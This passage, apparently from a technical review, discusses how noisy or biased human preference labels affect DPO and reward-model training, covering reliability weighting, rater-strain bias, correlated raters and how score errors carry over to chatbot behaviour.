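Giving suspicious labels less weight is gentler than deleting them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the gentler approach with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. The researchers randomly reversed some labels and compared the resulting chatbots with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50 means a chatbot was as good as the one trained on the original labels.

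| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.4 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 55.1 |

Ordinary DPO was much less robust here than the reward models of Afsharrad and colleagues seemed to be, but the comparison is inexact because a reversed label does more damage than a random one and the two studies used different measures. The weighted version did better than ordinary DPO even on the original labels, perhaps because those contain errors too. A reward model judged the chatbots' responses, and people might have disagreed with some of its verdicts.

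The weighting was inaccurate, however. It reduced the weight of only 30 to 31% of the reversed labels, and it also reduced the weight of 11 to 13% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 labels were reversed, a method with these rates would identify about 30 of them and wrongly suspect 99 to 117 of the other 900. Such mistakes may do little harm when they are spread across all kinds of labels, but they matter more when the suspected labels express the same minority view, as in the example with fast answers.

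Developers also have to decide what counts as an error. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a larger, noisy set. In its case study, raters who value emotional validation or non-intrusive support may choose one response even though the "true preference" favours the other. Someone in distress might well agree with those raters. A developer who treats their choices as noise has decided that the trusted labels represent what users should get. Removing the inconsistent raters from the harm-rating data would have raised a similar problem, because it would have made the labels stricter.

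### Errors that more labels do not remove

A larger dataset reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that all push in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could cause such directional errors. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading a lot of disturbing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

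Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating response by $\delta$. If the probability would otherwise be $p_0$, the overall probability is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. This raises the overall probability of choosing that response by 3 points. If unstrained raters are evenly split, the probability rises from 50% to 53%, and the Bradley–Terry score gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the shifted probability more precisely.

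Shared conditions can also make a shift harder to detect. Raters at the same vendor may have similar schedules, pay and material, so their labels are not fully independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of raters in the same group. The number of independent raters that would give the same precision is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} \approx 48.$$

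The standard error for an evenly split choice would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters, so a developer would be unlikely to notice a 3-point shift. The shift would be the same size if the raters were independent. If the raters were all under similar strain, neither checking their agreement nor testing the reward model on more of their labels would expose the shift.

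All these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet on whether the effect exists. Most of the evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little of it directly concerns people who compare chatbot responses. Even if raters are under strain, the strain may not change which responses they prefer.

Their audit plan starts with the chatbots. A pilot study would give 200 prompts, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary factual questions, to three versions of an open model from successive stages of training. It would then measure features such as how early each response validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to advice. The pilot would test whether these measures are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference. Some of the preference labels used to train these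 models came from another language model, GPT-4o.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with cumulative exposure to disturbing material. Testing this directly would require companies' records of individual raters. It would count against the hypothesis if raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, chatbots and instructions.

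If raters take breaks equally often on all pairs, the breaks shrink the estimates of preference strength but don't change their order. For example, if 30% of answers are random and have a response time of 10, preferences with drifts of 3 and 0.2 get estimates of 0.22 and 0.04, so the first seems about six times as strong as the second rather than 15 times. But if raters always label medical questions at the end of a shift, when they are hurrying, their preferences about medicine will seem stronger than their other preferences. More labels from the same schedule would only make the developer more confident in this mistake.

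Errors that depend on the content of a pair can persist in the same way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes experiments in which the probability of a reversed label depended on features such as length. DPO and a related method, SimPO, deteriorated fastest as the share of reversed labels grew. A method that also estimated the probability of a reversal deteriorated less. Its estimates closely matched the true probabilities, which the researchers knew because they had created the reversals. With real raters, such a method could mistake a genuine preference for short responses for a tendency to misjudge long ones.

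*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences about robot control with the reward that defined success at the task. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Random clicking would produce about 50%, so inattention alone probably doesn't explain this unless the samples were small. The raters may have judged by something else, such as how smoothly the robot moved. Training a reward model on more of these labels would improve its predictions of the raters' choices without making it any better at the task.

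### From the reward model to the chatbot

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If training works perfectly, a score gap of $r$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, and a developer could compensate by halving $\lambda$.

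A single adjustment cannot correct errors that affect some responses more than others. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and the developer uses the estimates from the earlier table as score gaps. A correct estimate of 0.20 would multiply the odds of the slightly better response by 2.7. The inflated estimate of 0.62, from fast clicks on the longer response, would multiply them by 22. The hypothetical shift of 0.12 from strained raters would multiply the odds of the validating response by 1.8.

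But training doesn't amplify every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model of how a chatbot learns from rewards in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In this model, training mostly increases the probability of responses that score above the chatbot's current average, and does so faster for those it already gives often. An error in a response's score therefore tends to do little harm if the score is still below average, or if the chatbot almost never gives that response.

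Overrating a common but poor response is more serious, because the chatbot may settle on it and take a long time to find anything better, even if the best response still has the highest score. Conversely, underrating a mediocre response can speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training concentrated on it and stalled. With its reward reduced to −1, training moved directly to the best response.

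This makes careless clicks on longer responses a particular concern. If a chatbot already writes long, mediocre answers, a reward model that overrates them could keep it writing that way. Random clicks could also slow training by shrinking the differences between the reward model's scores. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning was slow when those scores varied little.

They also trained four small language models with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the language model improved. The usual measure of accuracy predicted improvement poorly. A version that ignored some of the harmless errors usually did better, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4. These correlations depend partly on the errors of another reward model, whose scores were used in place of the responses' true quality. Still, they are a reason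 not to judge the harm from careless labels by benchmark accuracy alone. Reward models lost four points on RewardBench when a quarter of the grades were random, and that loss could correspond to a large or a negligible change in the chatbot.
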